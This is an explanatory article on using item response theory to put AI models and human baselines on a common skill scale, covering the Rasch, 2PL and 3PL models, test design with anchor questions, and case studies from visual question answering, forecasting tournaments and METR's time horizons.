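# Item response theory for comparing AI and human performance on different or unevenly hard questions

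## Why percent correct misleads, and how a response model separates skill from difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical methods that estimate each test taker's skill and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, developed it mainly in the 1950s and 1960s. Large examinations such as the TOEFL, the GRE and the SAT depend on it. IRT lets examiners report results on one scale even when some candidates take a harder version of an examination than others.

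Percent correct is even more misleading for comparing people with AI models, because people can answer so few questions. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) gave each online worker only 90 questions, which took about half an hour, to keep the workers engaged. By contrast, *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook by Truong and Koyejo (2025), uses the answers of 172 AI models to a pool of 217,268 questions. A model's score and a human baseline (the measured performance of a defined group of people under stated conditions) may well come from different questions, and one set may be much harder than the other.

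### The response matrix and percent correct

The data for any such comparison form a response matrix, a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each question. A test taker can be a person, a group of people treated as one, or an AI model. Each cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Percent correct is the average of a row.

Most of the cells are usually empty. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that no student takes every test and nobody runs every model on every benchmark. The row averages are then taken over different columns, so comparing them can mislead.

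Suppose an AI model gets 20 of 40 hard questions right, while a person gets 28 of 40 easy questions right. Their scores are 50% and 70%, but these percentages don't show which of them has more of the skill being tested. A low score can come from low skill or from hard questions, and one test taker's results look the same either way. The evidence about difficulty comes from how other test takers did on the same questions.

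Asking more questions of the same two kinds, say 400 hard and 400 easy, would make the 50% and the 70% more precise but no more comparable. Classical test theory, the dominant approach to test scores in the first half of the twentieth century, has the same limitation. It treats a score as the sum of a true score and a random error, and is mainly used to find out how much of the variation in scores is random error. *Item Response Theory*, a review by Sijtsma and Junker (2006), explains that the true score is the average a test taker would get over many repetitions of the same test in the same conditions. A true score therefore depends on both the test taker and the test, so a new set of questions brings a new true score.

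Percent correct has a milder defect even when everyone answers the same questions. Questions that every test taker gets right, or that all get wrong, don't distinguish between test takers, as Lalor and colleagues note, yet they count as much toward the score as any other question. If the model and the person above answered 40 more questions, so easy that both got all of them right, their scores would rise to 75% and 85%. The gap would halve from 20 points to 10 without any change in skill.

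### The Rasch model

A response model is a formula for the chance that a given test taker answers a given question correctly. The simplest one in common use carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's skill, b is the question's difficulty, and P is the chance of a correct answer. Skill and difficulty are on the same scale, and P depends only on the difference between them. A question's difficulty is the skill at which a test taker has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

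The scale is measured in logits. A chance expressed in logits is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A 50% chance means odds of 1, or 0 logits. Each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a test taker one logit above a question's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time, two logits above 88%, and three logits above 95%. The first logit adds 23 percentage points and the third only 7, because percentages, unlike logits, have little room left to move near 0% and 100%.

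Truong and Koyejo observe that many AI models give the same answer every time when run without random sampling, whereas a person may answer the same question differently on different days. For such a model, a 73% chance of a correct answer is more naturally read as the share it gets right among many questions of that difficulty.

### A ranking that reverses

For the scores of 50% and 70%, suppose earlier work has put all the hard questions at b = +1 and all the easy ones at b = −1. The standard way to estimate skill is to pick the θ that makes the observed answers most probable. Truong and Koyejo use the slope of the log-likelihood to show that, in the Rasch model, this is the θ at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number.

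The AI model got half its questions right, so its skill θ equals their difficulty, 1.0. The person got 28 right and 12 wrong, which gives odds of 2.33. The logarithm of those odds is 0.85, so the person's skill is 0.85 above the difficulty of the easy questions, at θ = −0.15. This reverses the ranking by percent correct. On a question halfway between the two sets, at b = 0, the expected success rate is 73% for the AI model and 46% for the person.

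The rule also works when difficulties vary within a set. If the model had faced 20 questions at b = 0 and 20 at b = 2 and again got 20 right, its estimate would still be 1.0, because a test taker with that skill would on average answer 73% of the easier half and 27% of the harder half correctly.

How far can one trust estimates from 40 answers? Sijtsma and Junker give the general formula for the statistical information in an answer, and in the Rasch model it reduces to P(1 − P) per question. The standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. For the model that total is 40 × 0.25 = 10, and the standard error is 0.32. For the person it is 40 × 0.21 = 8.4, and the standard error is 0.35. The gap between them is 1.15 logits with a standard error of 0.47, which leaves a 95% range from about 0.2 to 2.1. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the reversal,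 though the size of the gap is quite uncertain. (The formula also puts a number on the complaint about trivial questions. An answer from someone with a 95% chance of success carries about a fifth of the information of an answer from someone with a 50% chance.)

These standard errors treat the question difficulties as exactly known, and the reversal depends heavily on those difficulties. The hard questions are taken to be 2 logits harder than the easy ones. If the true gap were 0.85 logits, the AI model and the person would have equal estimated ability, and if it were any smaller, the person would be ahead, as in the raw scores.

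The two estimates also yield a prediction for questions that neither of them has answered:

| Question difficulty (b) | Model, expected success | Person, expected success | Gap in percentage points | Model's odds divided by person's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 70% | 18 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 73% | 46% | 27 | 3.2 |
| +1 | 50% | 24% | 26 | 3.2 |
| +3 | 12% | 4% | 8 | 3.2 |

The gap in percentage points ranges from 8 to 27 depending on which questions a tester picks, while the ratio of the odds stays the same. A test taker's odds of answering a question correctly are exp(θ − b). Dividing one test taker's odds by another's on the same question cancels b and leaves exp(θ₁ − θ₂), so the comparison between them does not depend on which question is used. Rasch called this property specific objectivity, and it is the reason to hope that scores from different question sets can be compared.

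Percent correct is still useful when everyone answers the same questions, because under the Rasch model it ranks test takers in the same order as θ. Once the difficulties are fixed in that model, the number of correct answers contains all the information in the data about a test taker's skill, regardless of which questions they got right. Lalor and colleagues report that high accuracy does not always go with a high skill score, but they use a fuller response model. In their model, questions also differ in discrimination (how sharply the chance of success rises with skill), so the skill score depends on which questions a test taker got right.

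In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled choices between pairs of stimuli as a difference plus random error. Sijtsma and Junker treat that work as IRT's most important probabilistic forerunner. In 1952 Frederic Lord applied much the same idea to a person answering a test question, using a curve taken from the normal distribution. Rasch published the simpler logistic version in a 1960 book. The formula had appeared earlier elsewhere, according to Truong and Koyejo, but Rasch added the requirement that comparisons between people should not depend on the choice of questions. Rasch (1961) argued for this requirement to statisticians at Berkeley in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*. The version that also allows for guessing dates from 1968, and van der Linden credits it to Allan Birnbaum. Machine learning researchers took up these methods much later.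 In 2016 *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, by Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, treated 128 classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) as the test takers and single data points as the questions, following a small trial with one type of classifier. In the same year Lalor and colleagues brought IRT to language processing, explicitly to compare programs with people.

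### Four assumptions

Although b cancels in the formula, this holds for real answers only if the formula describes them. Truong and colleagues stress that under a correct response model we can hope for skill estimates that don't depend on the choice of questions, but this is never guaranteed. It depends mainly on four assumptions.

One assumption is that a single skill accounts for success on all the questions. Benchmarks often violate this. Truong and Koyejo describe two AI models with identical averages, one strong in reasoning and weak in factual recall and the other the reverse. Both would get the same θ, but their scores would differ on a new test with more recall questions.

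Answers must also be independent of one another once skill is taken into account. If θ is known, knowing that a test taker got question 7 right should not help predict the answer to question 8. This condition fails when people learn during a long test or when several questions are about the same short story, two cases that Sijtsma and Junker discuss. An AI model given each question in a fresh session cannot learn during the test, but it can still misread the story and get all the questions about it wrong. Forty answers that depend on one another in this way contain less information than 40 independent ones, and the standard errors of 0.32 and 0.35 would then be too small.

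The chance of success must never fall as skill rises. This is roughly true for most questions, but Sijtsma and Junker report that small dips are common in real data. They describe how a dip might arise on a multiple-choice question if weak test takers use a crude method that sometimes hits the right option by luck, middling ones use an elaborate, half-correct method that leads them to a wrong one, and strong ones solve the question.

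The last assumption, that a question is equally difficult for everyone, is the most doubtful one when comparing people with models. Truong and colleagues worry about it even when comparing only AI models, because models differ in architecture, training data and training method far more than human examinees usually differ from each other. Any of these differences can make a question easier for one family of models than for another of equal overall skill. The differences between models and people are presumably larger. A model may have seen a question in its training data, and a person may easily answer a question about a picture that the model gets wrong. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, and it can undo the reversal above without showing up in the raw scores. Suppose the hard questions have a difficulty of b = +1 for people but b = 0 for models. Then 20 right out of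 40 means a skill of 0 for the model, and its lead over the person shrinks from 1.15 logits to 0.15, which is too small to count as a lead given the standard error of 0.47.

When the one-skill assumption fails, the failure often shows up in the same way. If some questions draw on recall as well as reasoning, they will be easier for the group with better recall, even when the groups reason equally well.

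### The arbitrary zero

Since only θ − b enters the formula, adding 5 to every skill and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction. The data therefore can't determine where zero is, so the analyst has to choose. Common choices are to set the average skill of the test takers, the average difficulty, or the difficulty of one question to zero.

The zero on the Celsius scale is also arbitrary, but this causes no confusion because everyone uses the same one, whereas skill scales have no agreed zero. If an analyst puts zero at the average of the test takers, a skill of 0 means the average person on a scale built from people's answers and the average model on a scale built from models' answers. The average model is an odd reference point because it depends on which models the researchers chose to run. For a scale built on people, Lalor and colleagues let the population set the unit as well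 as the zero, so a skill of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the people who supplied the answers. A skill of 1.0 in one publication may therefore not be comparable to a skill of 1.0 in another.

The choice of zero point doesn't affect comparisons within one well-connected response matrix, because every comparison is a difference and the constant drops out. It matters when the matrix falls into two separate blocks, with models answering one set of questions, people answering another, and no question or test taker in common. Then one can add 5 to every skill and difficulty in the models' block, leave the people's block alone, and fit all the answers exactly as well. The example assumed that the hard questions were 2 logits harder than the easy ones. That number can't be estimated from two separate blocks of answers, so the model could be far ahead of the person or far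 behind. Estimating it requires some link between the blocks, such as people who answered a few of the models' questions, and whether the data contain a link depends on who was given which questions.

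## Deciding who answers which questions

The surest way to put people and models on the same scale is to give every question to all of them, because each question's difficulty then cancels out of the comparison. But people can answer far fewer questions than AI models, so they nearly always answer only some of the set, and the main design decision is which questions to give each person.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 100 online participants and 20 AI models on 960 questions about images. The models answered all 960 questions, while each participant answered 240. The researchers spread the human answers evenly by rotating the questions through 96 versions of the session, so each question received about 25.

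A riskier design gives people a random half of the questions and AI models the other half. The two groups share no questions, so the comparison depends on the halves being about equally hard. Suppose the difficulties of 80 questions have a standard deviation of 1 logit. The average difficulties of two random halves will then typically differ by about 0.22 logits. In the earlier example, where the gap between the AI model and the person had a standard error of 0.47, this would raise the standard error to about 0.52. The increase is small, but it doesn't account for differences in difficulty if someone picked the halves by hand. Exam boards can randomise the candidates instead, by handing out two versions of a paper alternately around the room. Nobody can randomly assign test-takers to be people or models, so this design has to randomise the questions.

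The third design keeps separate question sets and adds some shared questions, called anchors. Analysts often use this design because the human data already exist and they can't retest the same people. A test taker who answers questions from both sets can also serve as an anchor. Either way, the analyst assumes the anchor is the same in both data sets.

### Why the sets must overlap

In the earlier example, where only the person answered the easy set and only the AI model answered the hard set, both of these fits describe the answers equally well:

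| | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|
| Person's skill | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Difficulty of the easy set | −1 | −1 |
| Model's skill | 1 | −2 |
| Difficulty of the "hard" set | 1 | −2 |
| Person's expected success on the easy set | 70% | 70% |
| Model's expected success on the "hard" set | 50% | 50% |
| Model's lead over the person, in logits | 1.15 | −1.85 |
| Person's expected success on the "hard" set | 24% | 86% |

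The second fit subtracts 3 from both the model's skill and the difficulty of its questions. The last row shows how to choose between the fits. If the person tries ten of the hard questions, the first fit predicts about two right answers and the second about nine.

If one person answers ten hard questions on top of the 40 easy ones, the estimated difference in difficulty between the two sets has a standard error of about 0.8 logits. With twenty people of the same skill, the standard error falls to about 0.2. Running the models on the people's questions is usually a cheaper way to get overlap, but it works less well if those questions are so easy for the models that their answers carry little information.

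The overlap between test takers can be indirect. The response matrix can be seen as a network, with a point for each test taker and each question and a line for each answer. Under the Rasch model, one can estimate the gap in ability between two test takers if a path of lines joins them. Suppose a person and a new model share no questions, but an older model answered some of the person's questions and some of the new model's. Adding the gap between the person and the older model to the gap between the older model and the new one gives the gap between the person and the new model. The errors accumulate. If each of those gaps has a standard error of 0.47, their sum has a standard error of about 0.66, and a path with four such steps has one of 0.94. Shared questions that everyone gets right add lines to the network but don't help estimate the gaps.

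Nydick, Liao and Lockwood (2026) face this problem at the language-learning company Duolingo, where each test taker sees a tiny fraction of a large bank of questions. In *A Scalable Parametric Item Calibration Engine (SPICE)*, they note that fixing the average and spread of skill in one group of test takers sets the scale for all the other groups only if the answers connect the groups well enough.

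Software may still report a gap when nothing connects the two blocks. If the analyst assumes that people and models all come from one population with an average skill of zero, the program pulls the estimates for both blocks toward that average and returns a definite answer, but that answer comes from the assumption.

### Choosing and testing the people

The people who answer the questions should come from the group named in the claim, such as 14-year-olds for "better than the average 14-year-old" or virologists for "better than a virologist". Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, criticize many benchmarks for using whoever was easy to recruit, such as crowd workers for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and six university students for MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Results from such samples hold only for the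 people tested. Fang and colleagues took their questions from the 2011 round of TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science, so they could compare models with 56 defined populations of students.

The number of people matters separately from the number of questions. If skill varies in the population with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the average of six randomly chosen people has a standard error of 0.41 logits, even if each of them answers a million questions. For 100 people it is 0.10. (Six volunteers from one university department are a different matter, because no formula says how far they are from everyone else.)

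Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of people. Kang and colleagues showed participants each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and showed the question either only after the image or both before and after it. People who glimpsed the image and then saw the question got 66.9% right. With the question first and unlimited viewing time, they got 81.0%. On one of the ten benchmarks that supplied the questions, the difference between conditions reached 24 points. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people in the glimpse condition, but only six did in the easiest one. In logits, the gap between 66.9% and 81.0% is about 0.75, or two-thirds of the model's lead over the person in the table's first fit. Estimating question difficulty doesn't remove this gap, because the questions were the same in every condition.

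The answer format also has to match. Kang and colleagues had cut every question down to two options. When they restored the original two to five options on 192 questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. On V\*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, people reached only 60.6% even in the best condition, while the published human score is 98.95%. The details may have been too small to see on a fixed-size screen, in which case the low score reflects the display rather than human ability.

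To compare people with models, Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, letting them view the image at their own pace, and using the same questions, options and scoring for both. Where small details matter, people should be able to zoom in, or the human score should be labeled as limited by the display. Kang and colleagues don't treat the result as a ceiling on human performance.

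Pay and session length also matter, because a careless wrong answer looks just like a lack of skill. Someone who would get 90% right on two-option questions but clicks at random on a tenth of them has an expected score of 86%, a drop of nearly 0.4 logits. Kang and colleagues put eight attention checks in each session and kept only participants who failed at most two.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, developers with a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests. Those without a human baseline should explain why.

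Few published baselines come close to this. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the studies may still have been careful, but readers can't reconstruct what the people did, including analysts who later want to put those scores on a common scale with a model's.

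### Setting up the models

On the AI side, the test taker is a model together with its prompt, its tools and the amount of reasoning it may do, so "GPT-5.1" alone is too vague a label for a row in a response matrix. In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus entered eight models in a tournament twice each, at a standard setting and at a higher reasoning effort. All eight scored better at the higher effort. For GPT-5.1, it raised the average score from 4.6 to 11.3 and the rank among Metaculus's 65 in-house bots from outside the top twelve to first.

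The number of attempts allowed is also part of how the test taker is defined. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five. If the scorer accepts the best of five, a person who submits one answer is being compared with five runs of the model rather than one.

It is also a mistake to enter repeated runs of one model as separate test takers. If a model gives the same answers in all 20 runs, the 20 rows of data are copies. Entering them as 20 test takers turns 40 answers into 800 and shrinks the standard error of the model's skill from 0.32 to 0.07, though the copies add no information.

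Random sampling makes the rows differ a little, but usually not enough to make them independent. Suppose two runs' answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.8 after accounting for skill and difficulty. The standard correction for clustered data divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation. With 20 runs the divisor is 16.2, so they carry about as much information as 1.2 independent runs. Adding runs improves the estimate of how this model does on these 40 questions, but it adds little information about how the model would do on another 40, which is what a skill estimate is for.

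Entering the same model repeatedly also distorts the estimates of question difficulty. Suppose ten other models try a question and eight get it right, while the repeated model has some quirk that makes it fail every time. The success rate is 8 out of 11, or 73%, if that model is entered once, but 8 out of 30, or 27%, if it is entered 20 times. If all the models have similar skill, the extra entries make the question look 2 logits harder, and anyone else who answers it correctly gets too much credit.

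The simplest remedy is to merge the runs into one row. Metaculus's in-house bots each make five forecasts per question and submit one combined forecast, and Kang and colleagues averaged each model's results over up to five wordings of the prompt. Near-copies cause a milder version of the same problem. Eleven of the Metaculus bots ran the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups, and counting them as eleven independent test takers would give that model's pattern of answers far too much weight.

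### People and bots forecasting the same events

Forecasting makes all of this harder because the questions expire. Once an event has happened, a newer model may know the outcome, so researchers can't fairly test this year's models on questions people answered two years ago. Forecasts are also probabilities, commonly measured with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. As *An IRT forecasting model* explains, a forecaster's average Brier score depends on which events that person chose to forecast, much as percent correct depends on the questions.

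Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and bots forecast the same events during the same weeks, so it doesn't need to estimate how difficult each event is to forecast. In its spring 2026 tournament, bots forecast 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, which Metaculus had drawn at random with some constraints on timing. It combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. On a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the professionals'. A score of −5 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 5% less probability than the professionals did.

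Metaculus chose the bot team using only the questions that the professionals did not answer. With 173 bots in the tournament, some would do well on any 99 questions by luck, so picking the top ten on the 99 questions the professionals answered would have biased the comparison in the bots' favor.

The conditions still differed. The professionals had three days per question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that window, so they may have had slightly fresher news, but they did not see what the people had written. The result therefore applies to a team of experts who can confer, on events that nearly all resolve within a few months.

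*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question in the latest round (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, when the bots gave actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The latest figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are also consistent with a true lead of 5 points for either side. Although the teams nearly tied, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

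A larger test might separate the two teams. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, found that its own system outscored the best single competitor by 0.010, give or take 0.003, on 1,810 shared questions. With 99 questions, the uncertainty would be about 0.013, which is larger than the lead. The bots could easily answer thousands more questions, but the professionals' time limits the size of the test, as it does in most human baselines.

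### People and AI systems with no questions in common

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them for the first time on questions taken from prediction platforms. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, compares AI systems with people very differently from Metaculus. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024. AI systems have been answering new questions ever since.

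GPT-4.5, the best model on the benchmark in autumn 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters. The two were compared only through intermediate models, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. For questions generated from datasets, such as whether an economic indicator will rise, they estimate one number for each forecaster and one for each question, and treat a Brier score as the sum of the two plus error. This resembles the Rasch model on a different scale. Under their method, a hard question is assumed to add the same amount to everyone's Brier score.

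For questions from prediction platforms, the market price already serves as an anchor. The benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question, which in effect treats the market as a test taker that answered everything. On the 57 such questions from the 2024 round that had resolved, Dominus calculates a Brier score of 0.0830 for the superforecasters and 0.1003 for the market, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on different questions, is −0.0220.

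Comparing these two numbers assumes that the market was as good a forecaster in 2026 as in 2024. If the market has become worse, part of Cassi's lead comes from that decline. The comparison also assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market doesn't depend on how hard the question is, and Dominus shows that it does. When the market's Brier score rises by 1 unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two-thirds of a unit, so beating the market is easier on hard questions. This matters little here, because correcting for the mix of questions that the superforecasters got moves their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

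The information forecasters could see makes a much larger difference. The published results use the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. People and AI systems could both see a market price from ten days before the forecasts were due. Dominus finds that the institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with that price and 51.5 without it, barely above 50, the score from always answering 50%. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. By comparison, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6, a difference of one point.

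The index's zero point also moves. In April 2026 the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions, compared with 75.8 for the nearest AI system, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traces the drop to how the benchmark converts adjusted scores into index points. It first adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions resolved so far, and that average had risen by 37%. A new system's August score therefore can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' April score.

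It is still unclear whether the AI systems really forecast as well as the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters, and warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update as a team. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, and adjusting for question difficulty can't address it. The institute plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If the superforecasters and current AI systems get the same questions, that round will restore the direct overlap that the benchmark has lacked since 2024.

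## Choosing the response model

The examples so far use the Rasch model, which estimates only one number per question and so can work with few answers. It assumes all questions separate strong test takers from weak ones equally well, and nobody gets a question right by guessing. Other response models drop these assumptions but need more data, and human data are usually scarce.

An analyst can check the Rasch model by grouping test takers by estimated skill and comparing each group's success rate on a question with the rate the model predicts. If the success rate rises with skill more steeply or more gently than predicted, the question's discrimination differs from that of the other questions. If the rate levels off well above zero among the weakest test takers, they are probably guessing.

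### Questions that differ in discrimination

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) gives each question its own discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1 throughout, this is the Rasch model. A test taker whose skill is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of success if a = 1, 88% if a = 2 and 62% if a = 0.5. (Some publications put an extra factor of 1.702 in front of a, which brings the curve close to the older normal curve. Their discriminations look smaller for the same slope.)

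The two-parameter logistic (2PL) model weights each right answer by its question's discrimination, a. Suppose 40 questions all have difficulty b = 0, half with a = 2 and half with a = 0.5. One AI model answers 14 of the high-discrimination questions and 6 of the others correctly, while another answers 6 and 14. Both score 50%, and the Rasch model estimates both abilities at 0. The 2PL model estimates them at 0.29 and −0.29.

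Letting the discrimination a vary between questions loses Rasch's specific objectivity. Dividing one test taker's odds by another's still cancels the difficulty b, but it leaves exp(a(θ₁ − θ₂)), which depends on the question. With an ability lead of 1.15, the AI model in the earlier example has 3.2 times the person's odds on a question with a = 1, 10 times if a = 2, and 1.8 times if a = 0.5. It stays ahead on every question, but no single odds ratio describes its lead.

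The weights also depend on whose answers are used to estimate them. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted a 2PL to each MMLU subject. In high school government and politics, AI models with similar average scores fell into separate bands of estimated skill, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral's. If people took the same test, this 2PL would weight their answers by how well each question separates AI models, whether or not it separates strong people from weak ones.

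*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the Rasch model and the 2PL on 53 sets of answers from benchmarks in several languages, and the 2PL fits better on all 53. With the 2PL, the typical probability that the fitted model gives to the observed answer rises from about 84% to 88% on MMLU and from 65% to 68% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. But the 2PL's extra parameter lets it reproduce any Rasch fit, so it should never fit the same data worse, and comparing the models on new data would be fairer.

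Discrimination estimates often replicate poorly on new data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested this on two benchmarks of harmful requests by splitting the AI models into two halves and fitting each half separately. The 25 questions that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates toward typical values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

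With very few test takers, the estimates can become unusable. If everyone above a certain skill gets a question right and everyone below it gets it wrong, the best-fitting slope (the question's discrimination) is infinite. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, compared estimates from smaller groups of AI models with those from all 140 in their data. With 50 models, the error in the discriminations was about 29, too large for the estimates to be useful. With 100 models, it was 0.9.

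### Guessing

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a guessing floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a four-option question, the guessing floor c is about 0.25, so even a test taker with very low skill answers correctly about a quarter of the time. A test taker whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, halfway between c and 1.

Suppose someone gets 40% right on four-option questions that all have a = 1 and b = 0. Ignoring guessing, the skill estimate is ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41. With the floor, the share this person would get right without guessing is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20, and the estimate drops to ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39. The same calculation for other scores gives:

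| Score on four-option questions | Skill if guessing is ignored | Skill with a 25% floor | Overestimate from ignoring guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −2.64 | 1.79 |
| 40% | −0.41 | −1.39 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.13 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.87 | 0.33 |

Ignoring the guessing floor inflates every ability estimate, especially the lowest ones, so it makes gaps look too small. The gap between scores of 40% and 90% is 2.60 logits without the floor and 3.26 with it. In the HumanVQA study, where every question had two options, including a 50% floor widens the gap between the hardest and easiest viewing conditions from 0.75 logits to 1.16, which is about as large as the AI model's lead over the person in the earlier example.

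The guessing floor matters most when people and AI models answer in different formats. Suppose a person gets 40% on four-option multiple-choice questions, and an AI model gets 40% on equally hard questions by writing out its answers. Without the floor, they appear equally able. With it, the AI model's estimated ability is almost a full logit higher.

Guessing also makes answers less informative. For the person who scored 40% on 40 questions, the standard error of the skill estimate is 0.32 without the guessing floor and 0.65 with it. With the floor, a score of 25% or below has no finite skill estimate.

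Estimating c for each question requires many answers from test takers who find that question very hard. The data in *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) contain 13.88 million student responses, an average of about 2,860 per question. HumanVQA had about 25 human answers per question. With so few, it is better to fix c in advance. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) does this even for a language test. In one version of its vocabulary test, c has one value for real words and another for invented ones.

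The obvious value for the guessing floor is 1 divided by the number of options, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that estimated floors often come out lower. This can happen when a tempting wrong option attracts people who don't know the answer. With a floor of 0.20 instead of 0.25, the score of 40% would give a skill of −1.10 instead of −1.39. Since the choice of floor changes the result by about 0.3 logits, it makes sense to report weak test takers' skill under more than one floor.

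The meaning of c is unclear for AI models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) warns that it may reflect memorized answers or a preference for certain options. An AI model may also fall below the floor set by c if the scorer can't read its output, whereas a person who ticks boxes at random won't.

Adding a guessing floor improves fit modestly. The 3PL fits better than the 2PL on 43 of 53 sets of answers from multilingual benchmarks, but on MMLU the improvement is about a twentieth of that gained by moving from Rasch to the 2PL. On MGSM, where the answers are numbers and guessing rarely works, the two models' average fit is the same to three decimal places. Li and colleagues found the 3PL consistently better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but had mixed results elsewhere. Average fit is a poor guide to whether a human comparison needs a guessing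 floor, because if only a few test takers score near chance, misplacing them by a logit or two barely changes the average.

A fourth parameter can cap the chance of success below 1, which allows for careless slips and for questions with a wrong answer in the key. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that without this parameter, the 2PL and 3PL can fit strong models' failures only by changing the question's difficulty or discrimination. Fitting the full model to their data would have meant estimating about 80,000 parameters, so they first estimated skills from questions with normal response patterns and then fitted each question separately.

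For a typical human baseline, with a few dozen answers per question, the Rasch model with a fixed floor is usually the sensible default.

### Difficulty measured in human time

All these models estimate difficulty from the answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, takes it from how long people need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then fitted this formula to each AI model's results:

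P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the geometric mean time of the people who completed the task, and β is how fast the AI model's success falls as tasks get longer. The AI model's 50% time horizon, h, is the human time of tasks on which it has a predicted 50% chance of success. If log h is the skill and log t the difficulty, this is close to a 2PL. The main differences are that the difficulties are fixed and that the slope varies by AI model instead of by task. The floor is zero even though some of the shortest tasks had four options, but this affected only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

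The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so an AI model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes.

A time horizon of two hours means more to most readers than θ = 1.2 or a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks without a human unit. METR can also estimate each AI model's horizon separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old results.

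But measuring a horizon in human time doesn't put people on the scale as test takers. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for their human participants in the same way, it came to about 1.5 hours, although participants could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. They consider this artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded giving up early and moving on. Either way, a 12-hour horizon doesn't show that an AI model matches a person who has 12 hours.

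The unit also depends on who is timed. On a handful of METR's own coding issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI models' results fit the contractors' times better than the staff's.

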